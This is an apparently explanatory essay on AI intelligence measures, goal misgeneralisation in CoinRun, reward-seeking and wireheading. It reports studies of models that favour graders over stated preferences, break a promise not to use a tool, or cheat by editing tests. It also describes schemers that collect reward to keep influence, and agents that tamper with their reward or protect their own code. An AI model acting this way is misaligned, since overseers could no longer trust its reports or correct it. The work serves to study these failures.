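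If ε = 0.01, the two weights are in the ratio 100 to 1, so AIXI puts the chance that any action other than doing nothing leads to hell at 100/101. On a scale from 0 to 1, even an action that would otherwise earn the maximum has an expected value of only 1/101, or about 0.0099. If AIXI can expect 0.3 from doing nothing, it will therefore do nothing.

Experience doesn't correct the mistake, because the constructed environment and the ordinary mixture produce the same observations while AIXI does nothing. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. Similarly, nothing that happens in a valley can disprove a villager's belief that anyone who leaves it will die. AIXI can deviate from the policy only when it expects almost no reward from following it.

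Their results cover different sets of policies, and only some require a finite *lifetime*, a step after which rewards no longer count. All the results assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a finite number of possible actions and observations.

| Result | Policies covered | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Some prior makes the policy's next action the only optimal one, whenever following the policy has an expected value above ε | Any computable policy | Finite or infinite |
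| Some prior makes AIXI earn within ε of what the policy earns, in every environment | Any computable policy | Finite or infinite |
| Some prior makes the policy's actions the only optimal ones from start to finish | Any policy | Finite |
| A single prior makes all policies optimal at once | All policies | Finite |
| On any given test, AIXI with some other prior scores within ε of the minimum | AIXI with a badly chosen prior | Finite or infinite |
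| Some test gives AIXI at most ε, although the best attainable score is at least 1 − ε | AIXI with any prior | Finite or infinite |
| Some test gives the policy a score within ε of the maximum | Any computable policy | Finite or infinite |

The third result can cover every policy when the lifetime is finite, because a finite table can list all the responses the policy will need. The fourth result uses an *indifference prior*. If there are two actions, this prior works as though a fair coin decided before each step whether to swap them, so the agent's choice makes no difference to what it can expect. The machine needs one random bit for each step, so it has to be built for a particular lifetime, and the result fails if that lifetime is later extended.

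The sixth result resembles the game in which the first choice is final. Nearly all the weight goes to an environment that sends an agent to hell for taking AIXI's first action and gives it the maximum reward forever for taking any other. The last result shows that "do nothing" can score very close to the top. The dogmatic prior achieves this by making the alternatives worse, without increasing the reward for doing nothing.

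### Failures that no weighting removes

"Always left" scores 0 in the environment that rewards "right", whatever weight that environment has. The environment fixes the goal before the agent acts, so the agent's success or failure there is substantive. The weights determine how much each failure counts towards the total.

A high total can still be a success merely by definition if someone chooses the machine after seeing the policy. Building a dogmatic machine requires a copy of the policy it favours, much as writing the twitching robot's utility function required a record of its twitches. If an examiner built such a machine around "do nothing" and declared doing nothing highly intelligent, we would learn only how the examiner had built the machine.

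*Pareto optimality* does not depend on weights, but it cannot distinguish one policy from another. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has it. Given any policy and any rival that behaves differently, there is a computable environment that, from the point where they first differ, always rewards the first policy and never rewards the rival.

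Weights make failure possible again, but choosing them requires a judgement about what matters. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that weighting assumes we can meaningfully compare environments and combine them into one measure. This is the same problem as setting an exchange rate between a taxi's earnings and its punctuality.

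### Looking for a natural machine

The measure remains influential despite these results. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Legg and Hutter, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that runs beyond human level and ends at Universal AI, the theoretical ideal that AIXI represents.

One way to defend the scale is to find a machine natural enough that choosing it isn't arbitrary. Markus Müller tried to do this by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines, based on how likely they are to simulate one another given the lengths of their interpreters, but no such distribution exists.

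Another proposal is to allow only machines that have short interpreters to and from some standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that somebody then has to choose the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that the limit on interpreter length would have to be strict. With ε = 0.01, a dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The interpreter in the other direction has to describe the standard machine, ε and the favoured policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. An indifference prior is easier to exclude, because its machine needs an extra bit for every step of the agent's lifetime.

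Legg and Veness accept that no universal machine is canonical. They choose BF, a programming language with eight symbols, because random programs are easy to generate in it. Each program acts as an environment and is limited to 1,000 computing steps per round. They expect the choice of machine to matter, but perhaps not enough to prevent a useful test. They also suggest that a more complex machine could imitate the real world, so that each challenge would come up about as often as it does in life. This would justify the weights independently of the agent being tested. A hospital choosing a robot could likewise give most weight to situations that arise on its wards.

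Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model as the machine. A program is then a prompt in ordinary language, and its length in bits depends on how improbable the words are under the model. "The kings and queens of England" is a short program on this machine because the model's weights already encode the list, whereas a minimal machine would need the names spelled out. Hernández-Orallo uses program length, with an allowance for running time, to estimate the difficulty of puzzles in which the solver continues a series. Twelve language models tended to do worse on the puzzles with higher estimates (correlation −0.79). This is evidence that the scale is useful for systems trained on human culture, but it is weak evidence about an agent with no knowledge of that culture.

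He also rejects any puzzle with two answers that follow from rules of similar length. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with c, if the *n*th letter appears *n* times, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. An earlier version of the test took the same precaution, and Legg and Hutter had noted that it makes the results less sensitive to the choice of machine.

Some critics object to favouring simple environments at all, so choosing a natural machine wouldn't satisfy them. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine almost the whole score.

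### Setting random behaviour to one half

A further repair gives random behaviour a score of exactly one half. For every environment, the test includes a mirror image with the same weight that swaps high and low rewards. In Legg and Veness's version, the first bit of each program determines whether the rewards change sign, so a random agent scores 0 on their scale of −100 to 100.

The repair works well for the left–right game, whose two environments are mirror images. With equal weights, "always left" and "always right" both score 0.5, and the learner scores highest, with 0.95. More generally, a policy that ignores its rewards, including "do nothing", can do no better than chance, because its losses in the mirror image cancel its gains in the original environment.

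The weights still matter for policies that respond to rewards. Suppose an agent first receives a reward of 1 or 0 that it can't influence, and then makes one choice between left and right. In some environments, the rewarded choice is left after a 1 and right after a 0. In others, it is right after a 1 and left after a 0. The mirror image of each environment, with 1s and 0s swapped, follows the same rule as the original, so symmetry doesn't determine how much weight each rule gets. If the first rule has a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, a policy that follows the first rule earns 0.9 on average from its choice, and one that does the opposite earns 0.1. Swapping the weights swaps these scores, while random behaviour still earns 0.5.

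### Replacing the measure

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* proposes comparing agents directly instead of giving each a score. An ultrafilter is a mathematical rule that, for any set of environments, counts either that set or the remaining environments as decisive. The comparison no longer depends on program length, but somebody has to choose the ultrafilter, and according to the paper, the method is harder to compute than Legg and Hutter's.

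In *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2022) attributes the problem to the separation between an agent's mind and the world it acts in. AIXI runs on one machine while the test may use another, so he describes the agent and its surroundings as parts of one system. He favours *weak* rules, which apply to as many cases as possible, over short descriptions. The rules of chess are weaker in this sense than a list of particular games, because they apply to every game. He claims that the resulting measure is both computable and objective. But counting how many tasks a set of rules can complete seems to give each task equal weight, and the number of tasks depends on how finely one describes the world.

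Leike and Hutter discuss a standard that an agent called BayesExp meets whichever machine is chosen. It requires the average gap between the value of the agent's behaviour and the best value still attainable to shrink to zero over time in every computable environment. AIXI doesn't meet this standard. But an agent can meet it by walking into a trap. In the game where the first choice is final, an agent that starts on the wrong side gets 0 from then on. That is also the best it can still get, so the gap is zero. BayesExp also has to explore so much that it takes actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

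## A trained game agent that ignores the coin it was rewarded for

In Legg and Hutter's test, the examiner knows what each environment rewards, but not what the agent has learned to steer towards. The two differed in a video game experiment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

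In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many to complete by memorising a few sequences of moves, and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places in new levels, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the right-hand end.

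The hospital robot in room A earned a perfect return for something its designer didn't want. The CoinRun agent's reward function, by contrast, rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent stopped earning the reward.

### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues counted failures of ability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable agent goes to the wrong place and reaches the end of the level without the coin.

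An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the researchers also estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level missed the moved coin less often than this, so they may not have ignored it entirely.

In a rerun of the experiment in the paper *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent didn't seek out the moved coin and kept moving right past it. It still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, a raw score that could be mistaken for evidence that it was trying to collect coins. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

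Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. In the 2% case, if an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of the randomised levels, as the rerun suggests, it loses less than 1% of the total reward (0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009).

Varying the coin's position slightly during training can also be enough to make the agent pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they scattered the cheese over a region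 around the corner during training, the agent still relied on the corner until the region was quite large.

### Several goals with the same score

On the training levels, the agent would have earned the same reward whether the 10 points were for touching the coin, reaching the end wall or getting as far right as possible. A perfect training score therefore fits all these goals equally well. An observer doing inverse reinforcement learning has a similar problem, but doesn't know the reward function. Here the designers wrote the reward function, and training still couldn't distinguish the goals because no training level scored them differently.

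Moving the coin showed that the agent wasn't steering towards it, but left open whether the agent was steering towards the end wall or simply to the right. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The CoinRun agent was an actor-critic system, and Jørgensen and colleagues attribute a single joint goal to the actor and critic in such systems. But this agent's actor and critic had learned different things. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions next to the wall, and these estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The actor kept running through the wall, past the point that the critic rated highest.

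The reward doesn't explain why the agent learned to go right in particular. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they depend on simpler features or give more frequent signs of progress. In another of their games, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory at the corner of the screen.

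### Whether the agent failed

Suppose the coin is halfway along a level and, as in training, touching it ends the level. The verdict depends on the goal:

| What the agent does | Reward | Getting the coin, as the designers intended | Going right, as the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps over the coin and reaches the end | 0 | Failure | Success |
| Runs into the coin by accident | 10 | Success by luck | Cut short |
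| Dies before reaching the coin | 0 | Failure | Failure |

Langosco and colleagues call the learned goal the *behavioural objective*, meaning the reward that the agent appears to optimise. Inferring this goal from behaviour can make the agent successful by definition. If an observer infers "go right" from the agent's run past the coin, that same run can't also show that the agent succeeded. But the permeable wall tested this inference, since the agent might have stopped there. The agent can also fail at going right, as it does when it dies early.

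The researchers' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation builds on *Agents and Devices* and addresses whether the agent has a goal at all. It compares how probable a run would be if the agent were pursuing some reward function with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed rule for responding to what it sees. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward but its run is more probable under a reward function than under a fixed rule.

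One test used simulated runs in a 20-by-20 grid. One policy always headed for the place where the goal used to be, and another wandered at random unless it came across a route it had memorised. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the first policy's behaviour was goal-directed, and about 7% for the second. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Sometimes we can't tell whether an agent failed even when we know its reward function. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They count this as misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted lines and not gems, and the training mazes don't show which the designer wanted.

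### A standard from the agent's history

A diseased heart that pumps badly still has the function of pumping blood. On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, this is because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, extends this idea to machines. Training preserves features of a system because their effects led to good feedback, so those features acquire the function of producing those effects.

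The system's history then sets the standard for whether it is malfunctioning, whatever it does now. A heart that stops doesn't acquire the function of lying still, whereas a utility function could reward the twitching robot for twitching. Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function, though. For example, a gas hose may go on leaking because its fumes overcome everyone sent to fix it. The account therefore needs some restriction, and Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in recognising natural selection and learning from feedback as sources of functions.

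A heart has a function but isn't an agent, so having a goal must take more than having a function. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird has an internal state that correlates with red pellets in front of it, and it learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because of the correlation. Dretske therefore counts the pecking as an action, because a thought about pellets governs it.

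Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets these conditions. It has internal states that correlate with pictures of pandas, and it learned to answer "panda" in those states because of the correlation. But it isn't pursuing anything. It was trained by *supervised learning*, in which the training process supplies the correct answer after each attempt. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next.

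A reinforcement learner receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its action affects the situation it faces next. To do well, it often has to take actions that earn nothing now but lead somewhere better. Butlin's example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. It estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each state, a quantity called *Q*. After each step it corrects the estimate in the direction of this error:

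reward + γ × *Q*(best next action) − *Q*(action just taken),

where γ is the discount. Suppose a jump onto a ledge earns 0 and a step from the ledge to a coin earns 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error. After one attempt, the estimate for the step is 5 and the estimate for the jump is still 0. On the next attempt, the error for the jump is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The program has begun to favour the jump because of what the jump leads to.

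On Butlin's account, a system is an agent only if it learned its behaviour through a process sensitive to this kind of *instrumental value*. A supervised network that learned to copy a reinforcement learner's every move still wouldn't be an agent, because its own training didn't depend on what each move led to. A language model that has only learned to predict the next word isn't an agent either, since its predictions in training don't affect the text it sees next. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps seems to provide the missing sensitivity.

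An agent is still an agent after its training stops, so the CoinRun agent is still one when it meets the moved coin. Its run past the coin looks like a malfunction, since training preserved its tendency to run right because doing so led to reward, and in the new level it doesn't. Calling this a malfunction doesn't imply that anyone is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that teleological theories treat functional norms as descriptive, not prescriptive.

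### The frog and the coin

Philosophers have long argued about a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its natural surroundings are mostly flies. If the frog snaps at a passing airgun pellet, it has made a mistake if the function of snapping is to catch food, but has succeeded if the function is to catch small, dark, moving things. Its ancestors did both at once, so their history seems to support either description. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls this indeterminacy problem one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of what mental states represent. He argues that existing accounts can't solve it and offers a new one based on explanation.

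The CoinRun agent has the same problem. Whenever it earned a reward in training, it had both touched the coin and reached the right-hand end. If its function is to reach the end, it performs perfectly when it runs past the coin to get there.

One reply is that the coin made the difference, because the game checked for the coin when it gave the reward and would have rewarded the agent for reaching a coin anywhere. Similarly, a frog that caught only pellets would have starved. But the same reasoning can be applied to the points. If a bug had given the agent 10 points without a coin, training would have reinforced its behaviour just as much, so perhaps the function is to raise the number of points. This fits Butlin's account of goals, which refers to greater reward.

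Dretske's conditions support the opposite conclusion, because they depend on what the agent detects. The coin had no discernible effect on the critic's estimates, so the internal states that guide the agent may correlate more with walls and open ground than with coins.

The agent's training history rules out many descriptions of its goal. Going left never led to the reward, so an agent that malfunctions and runs left has failed whether the goal was the reward number, the coin or the right-hand end of the level. But we can't tell from that history which of the three was the goal, because they always came together.

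### Whether agents aim at reward

In a 2022 essay called *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that even a very clever agent needn't come to value reward itself or try to raise the number. If a trainer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens what was active in the robot's network just before the reward, which might be something like "if there is rubbish in view, grab it". Training can't strengthen thoughts about reward if the robot didn't have any.

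Turner also denies that a reward function measures how good outcomes are. This is compatible with Abel and Ho's view that it expresses a preference. A designer who wants the agent to get the coin can express that preference through reward, and the agent can still learn to run to the right instead.

Selecting agents for high reward does not guarantee that they will want reward. Evolution similarly selected humans for reproductive success, but as Langosco and colleagues point out, people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

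*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, an online reply to Turner, accepts the narrower claim that a policy trained by current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximise its reward function. But it points out that the people who design these methods do aim for high reward. It therefore predicts that a more powerful method will produce something closer to a reward maximiser than the cheese-maze agent, whose creators only needed a policy good enough to study.

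In the comments, a reader distinguishes the reward function used in training from the number the agent receives. An agent could stop pursuing what the function rewards, or it could refrain from rewriting the program that produces the number. CoinRun is evidence only about the reward function, because the agent couldn't rewrite the program.

The CoinRun agent also had no concept of reward when its training began. A language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about them can occur early, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts. Turner has since conceded this.

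Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motivations would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. In their simplified model, a *reward-seeker*, which aims at reward itself, does as well as any agent can. So does a *schemer*, which wants something beyond training, such as long-term power, and collects reward to keep its influence. A combination of narrower motives can also earn full reward if together they happen to produce the right behaviour. An agent that wants what its developers intended does worse than all of these whenever the reward is flawed.

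A developer therefore can't tell from behaviour in training which of these it has produced. Mallen and Shlegeris expect the result to depend partly on which motives are simple, quick to act on or familiar from earlier training. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, warns that this model leaves out the effect of an AI system's reflection on its motives.

Variety in training fixed the CoinRun agent's behaviour, but it could also make reward-seeking more likely. An agent with a separate habit for each kind of task will struggle with a new kind, while "do whatever earns reward" applies to them all. *Physics of RL*, a post on LessWrong, develops this intuition formally. Training levels can place the coin away from the right-hand end, but if the reward function is correct, getting the coin earns the reward in every level.

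### Moving the coin in a model's beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a language model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards single quotation marks in program code, while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The choice of quotation marks doesn't affect how the code runs.

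Their measure is the gap

rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them.

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. An earlier version, which described only one party's preference, didn't work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a model that sees them there may think it is being tested and behave accordingly.

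They applied the method to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots favoured the grader more strongly on average, whether the alternative was users, the leadership or EU law. The gaps in comparisons without the grader changed much less. The trend was clear in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise this often:

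| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. The large gap therefore came from the copy that started keeping its promise once it believed the grader wanted honesty. The early snapshot became much more honest after reading either set, perhaps because both sets discuss honesty so much.

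The preferences in the documents were fictional, so the model couldn't earn the reward they described. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 to a prospector in a valley without gold. Højmark and colleagues change only the belief, which lets them detect an attempt that cannot succeed.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, another language model, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised its training more than Kimi K2.5 had.

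The method doesn't always give the expected answer. When the researchers deliberately trained a model to please users, it still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to the model's training rather than to the measure, because the model had started with a bias towards the grader. The evidence of a rising trend also comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

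Højmark and colleagues cite related evidence from Anthropic's study of its own models' internals. In about 5% of the training episodes sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Being aware of a grader doesn't mean wanting its approval, but the lower reward suggests that this model was using that awareness.

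A model that follows the grader may value approval for its own sake or use it to protect some other aim, and Højmark and colleagues' measure counts both as reward-seeking. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* concludes "we can't tell what it is" in its discussion of o3's reasoning late in this kind of training, which people often took as a sign that the model was just seeking reward on each task.

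Mallen and Shlegeris describe a test that might help, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker will accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove this tendency. A model that cares more about keeping its influence will refuse to avoid detection. But a model that shares its developers' aims would also refuse, so developers can't tell from a refusal which kind they have.

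## An agent that can set its own reward signal

The CoinRun agent could ignore the coin, but it couldn't change the number of points it received. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an agent would do if it could. They imagined a *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the box. The world sends back an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. An agent whose reward is part of the observation can therefore choose its own reward.

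Suppose the hospital robot now has a camera, and its reward is 1 for each step in which the camera shows the patient. She moves about the ward, and a robot that follows her as well as it can keeps her in view for six steps in ten, on average. Its expected reward is 0.6 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its expected return is 6. If it instead taped a photograph of her over the lens, it would receive 1 at every step, for a return of 10, while leaving the patient unattended.

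| What the robot does | Return it receives | Return if reward followed the real patient |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps up with the patient | 6 | 6 |
| Keeps up for ten steps, then tapes on the photograph | 7.39 | 3.91 |
| Tapes on the photograph at once | 10 | 0 |

Researchers call an agent setting its own reward signal *wireheading*, after a 1954 experiment by Olds and Milner in which rats could press a bar that sent current into the reward centre of their brains. The rats neglected eating to press it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy for a reinforcement learning agent, because in both cases an action raises the reward signal directly.

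### Which agents use the box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents, all modelled on AIXI, that differ mainly in what gives them utility. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of the results have full proofs.

| Agent | What it gets utility for | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
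| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet its goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible descriptions of its environment | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to decide whether the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let the best possible future have a value of 1. Using the box is worth at least *P*. Not using it is worth at most 0.6*P* + (1 − *P*), even if everything goes perfectly when there is no box. Using the box is better once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

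Replacing the quantity with a target state doesn't help if the agent judges from its observations whether it has reached the state. The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step it takes. If finding the patient takes ten steps and a convincing sequence of fake images takes four, the agent will use the box once *P* exceeds 2⁴/2¹⁰, or 1 in 64.

The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception because it can't learn anything about the world from a program it wrote itself. The argument concerns an ideal version of this agent that already knows how its environment works, and doesn't rule out occasional use of the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But a robot that only wants to be surprised would be of little use to a hospital that wants company for a patient. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011)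 objects that such agents are too specialised and looks for a remedy that suits the goals people give to machines.

### Whether the agent in the box has succeeded

"From the agent's perspective, it is just doing its job," Ring and Orseau write, though the agent probably fails at the task its designers wanted done. If success means getting reward, the robot with the photograph has succeeded completely, since no behaviour could bring it more than 10. The robot had the goal of a high number before it acted, and a robot without any tape would have got 6, so its success isn't true by definition.

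Once the agent controls the box, though, it can fail in very few ways. Ring and Orseau show this by letting the environment rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that sets the box to output 0. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to keep its own code intact. Before using the box, a goal-seeking agent might also try to make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

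If reward is instead a measure of success, the robot has only corrupted the measure, like a dieter who adjusts the bathroom scales and gets a lower reading without losing weight.

Each view is right about a different goal. Ring and Orseau define their reinforcement-learning agent's utility as the reward signal, so the first view is true of that agent by definition. The hospital robot's designer wanted the patient to have company, so the second view is right about her goal. We can't infer what a trained robot pursues from Ring and Orseau's definition because, as Turner argued, training by reward needn't produce an agent that aims at reward.

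### Russell's hunger and Wittgenstein's punch

Philosophers had a similar dispute about human desire in the 1920s and 1930s. In *The Analysis of Mind*, Russell begins with a hungry animal. It is restless, goes where it has often found food and sniffs about until it eats. It may then lie down and sleep. Russell calls this series of movements a *behaviour-cycle* and defines its *purpose* as the result that ends it, normally with a period of quiet. On his account, the animal desires that result while the cycle lasts.

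An animal looking for food needn't be thinking of it. A bird building its first nest can't foresee the chicks, so Russell thinks an impulse must drive each step. He describes primitive desire as a push away from discomfort rather than a pull towards an imagined goal. He also defines discomfort by its effects: a sensation is uncomfortable if it prompts movements that tend to end it.

On this account people can be wrong about what they want, since only experience shows what will end a discomfort. Russell imagines a jilted lover who is too proud to admit he wants revenge and decides he wants to travel round the world. He goes, but he is still restless and finds the East disappointing until he hears that the woman who left him has been jilted herself.

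If the hospital robot hunts for the patient and stops as soon as the photograph is up, then by Russell's definition the photograph was the purpose of the hunt. Ludwig Wittgenstein, who criticised this kind of theory in *Philosophical Remarks* and elsewhere, thought such conclusions absurd. *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, by Baumann, quotes Wittgenstein's best-known example, in which a man wants an apple and somebody takes away his appetite by punching him in the stomach. This kind of theory implies that the man wanted the punch, because the punch ended his desire.

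Baumann distinguishes *fulfilling* a desire, which means making its content true, from *satisfying* it, which means ending the craving. Suppose Annie wants a ham sandwich. If she eats one and is still hungry, she has fulfilled her desire without satisfying it. A cheese sandwich that left her content would satisfy the desire but not fulfil it. Wittgenstein held that a desire has its content from the start, so what someone wishes for is settled even if they never get it.

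Russell's definition makes an exception for cycles interrupted by death, accident or a new cycle, so a defender could count the punch as an interruption. But Russell limits "accident" to cases where physical laws alone move the body, such as a fall from a cliff, and a lost appetite doesn't fit that description well. The defender would need another way to tell an interruption from a purpose, and the obvious way is to ask what the man wanted.

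Baumann sides with Wittgenstein about the content of desires but thinks Russell identified something important about how people know their own desires. If Annie keeps getting what she says she wants but never feels satisfied, she has some reason to doubt that she wants it.

If the robot's goal was to be with the patient, the photograph is like the punch, since it ends the search without fulfilling the goal. For Ring and Orseau's agent, a reward of 1 is more like the apple, because it is exactly what the agent's utility function specifies. Wittgenstein's objection shows that we can't identify a goal from whatever stops the behaviour, but we can't use it to work out which goal a machine has. A designer who wants the machine's goal to be about the patient has to build that in.

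### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard looked for a way to do this by considering his own motives. He cannot see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and from this he infers that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares about them, he has a reason to avoid delusions that would mislead him about how they are. He can still watch a film, because it changes his picture of a make-believe world, not of the real one.

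His proposed agent likewise works in two steps. It first infers a model of its environment from everything it has observed and done, and then calculates utility from the model. If the robot's utility is 1 when it is with the patient and 0 otherwise, its expected utility for a step is

*u* = P(with the patient | everything observed and done) × 1 + P(not with her | everything observed and done) × 0.

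The robot's own actions are part of the evidence, so its model includes the fact that it taped a photograph over the lens. It therefore can't learn where the patient is from the picture. Since it can't keep up with her without seeing her, the plan is worth about 0 instead of 10, which is less than the 6 that keeping up is worth.

Hibbard demonstrates this with two simple examples and doesn't prove it for any broad class of agents. The designer also has to write a utility function about things in a model the agent hasn't learned yet. To specify a person, the designer might supply a name, an address and some photographs, and the agent would then look for something in its model that matches them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. The method can't work in an environment the designer knows nothing about, though Hibbard expects it to work in the physical world.

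The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard regards this as a minor worry, because an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, it may mistake a dangerous object for a harmless one and injure itself.

A utility that depends on what people value creates a different problem, because the robot could raise it by changing the patient so that she no longer minds being alone. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He proposes that the agent evaluate outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so that it gains nothing by altering those values.

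### Judging the future by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) separates two ways for an agent to interfere with its reward. It can tamper with the *input* to the reward function, as the robot does with its photograph, or as a self-driving car would if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. It can also tamper with the *reward function* itself, the program that turns the input into a number. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. Both differ from exploiting a badly chosen reward, as the hospital robot did when it stayed in room A.

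Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy for the second kind in 2007. An ordinary agent values each future state by the reward function that will be in force then. Schmidhuber's agent uses the one in force now. If *R*ₜ is the reward function at step *t*, the agent at step *k* changes what it maximises in this way:

*R*ₖ₊₁(state at *k* + 1) + *R*ₖ₊₂(state at *k* + 2) + … becomes *R*ₖ(state at *k* + 1) + *R*ₖ(state at *k* + 2) + …

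Suppose the robot could rewrite its reward function to give 1 for everything. The resulting future would be worth 10 under the new function but 0 under the present one, because the robot would never see the patient. The robot therefore does better, by its present function, to leave the function unchanged and earn 6.

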